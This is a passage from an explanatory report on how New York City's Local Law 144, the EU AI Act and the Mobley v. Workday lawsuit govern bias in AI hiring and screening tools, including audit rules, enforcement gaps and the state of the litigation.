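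- They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year.
- They must publish a summary of the latest results on a website.
- They must tell candidates in the city that they use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation.

The audit has to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that it covers only disparate impact and leaves out other protected groups. An employer can therefore comply without testing for the disability and age penalties that some experiments have found. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though someone suing under another law might use the figure.

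For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This is convenient for an auditor who doesn't know each employer's cut-off, but it tests every tool as if the employer selected half its applicants. The tool in the table above would get a ratio of 0.92 even if the employer interviewed only the top 1%, where the true ratio is 0.77. The invented screener with different returns to experience would get a perfect 1, because its median score is 60.

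Many employers may not need an audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement. An employer could argue that its recruiters make the decisions, even though people in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues mostly followed the recommendations they saw. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether the law applies to them.

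In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its hiring-tool law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. Because the department relies on complaints, lost calls limit its ability to impose penalties, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

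These findings are about paperwork and enforcement, so they aren't evidence that the tools were biased. A tool could also have a fully compliant audit and still be unfair.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which imposes duties on both the company that provides the system and the employer that uses it.

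Providers must manage the system's risks, examine their data for possible biases, keep technical documentation, and design the system to log events and allow human oversight. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently over its lifetime. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell workers and applicants that the system is in use.

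Several of these duties address problems that an impact ratio misses. A screener that changes its top five every time it runs would be hard to reconcile with the consistency requirement. Under the Act, human overseers should also be aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. But the Act requires no particular impact ratio, and accuracy depends on what it is measured against. A provider that measured accuracy as agreement with recruiters' past decisions could report a high figure without any evidence about job performance.

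The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to recruitment. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the same date and lists employment among the fields affected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

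### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American lawsuit over AI screening began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells recruiting software to employers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied through Workday's platform for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for, and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé lists his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995, so software could infer his race and age.

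The Workday case may not involve a large language model. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday calls the feature artificial intelligence. A ruling about it would still matter for language models, because Judge Rita Lin's reasoning depends on the task an employer delegates, not on the technology.

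In the July 2024 ruling, Lin decided that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, because its tools allegedly take part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. A spreadsheet plays no such part, she reasoned, so the company that sells it isn't an agent even if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether the tools had rejected Mobley or discriminated against anyone. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate.

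Three more named plaintiffs have since joined, and Lin ruled on their latest complaint on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, go through the order claim by claim. This is where the main claims stood after it:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people | Continues |
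| Discrimination under California law, including against applicants elsewhere | Continues, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from California |
| Screening out disabled people through proxies such as medical leave | Continues |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed, because the plaintiff had no permission to add it |
| Workday's liability as an employer for screening its own applicants | Struck out for the same reason |
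| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in 2024 |

Workday also disputed the age claim, arguing that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have accepted that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. Older applicants' rights may therefore depend on where they sue, which matters because the age penalty is one of the clearer ones in the experiments on language models.

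Mobley's rejections are suggestive but weak evidence of bias. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, only about four in 10,000 people would fail 100 times in a row. But applicants' chances differ, each person tends to send much the same résumé everywhere, and people who keep getting rejected keep applying. A long run of rejections could reflect a biased tool, or something else about the applicant that many employers dislike.

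Data on real applicants would be much better evidence, but the plaintiffs have struggled to get it. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, which the plaintiffs had not shown it controlled. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that the results can stay confidential. New York's law, by contrast, requires employers to publish at least a few numbers.

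Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson told HR Dive that the company's tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology considers applicants' qualifications but not their race, age, disability or other protected traits. The last point, if true, would help Workday defend against a claim of disparate treatment, but it wouldn't settle a claim of disparate impact, which concerns neutral criteria that disadvantage a group.

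The next dispute is over who can sue together. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's main arguments: each employer configures the tools differently, there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data don't include it.

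Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, this seriously challenges the claim that the feature caused the rejections. It isn't conclusive, because rejection rates can differ even when the descriptions are similar, and employers that use the feature may differ from the others in size or selectiveness.

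Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The hearing concerns whether the applicants can proceed as a group, and neither outcome would settle whether the tools discriminate.
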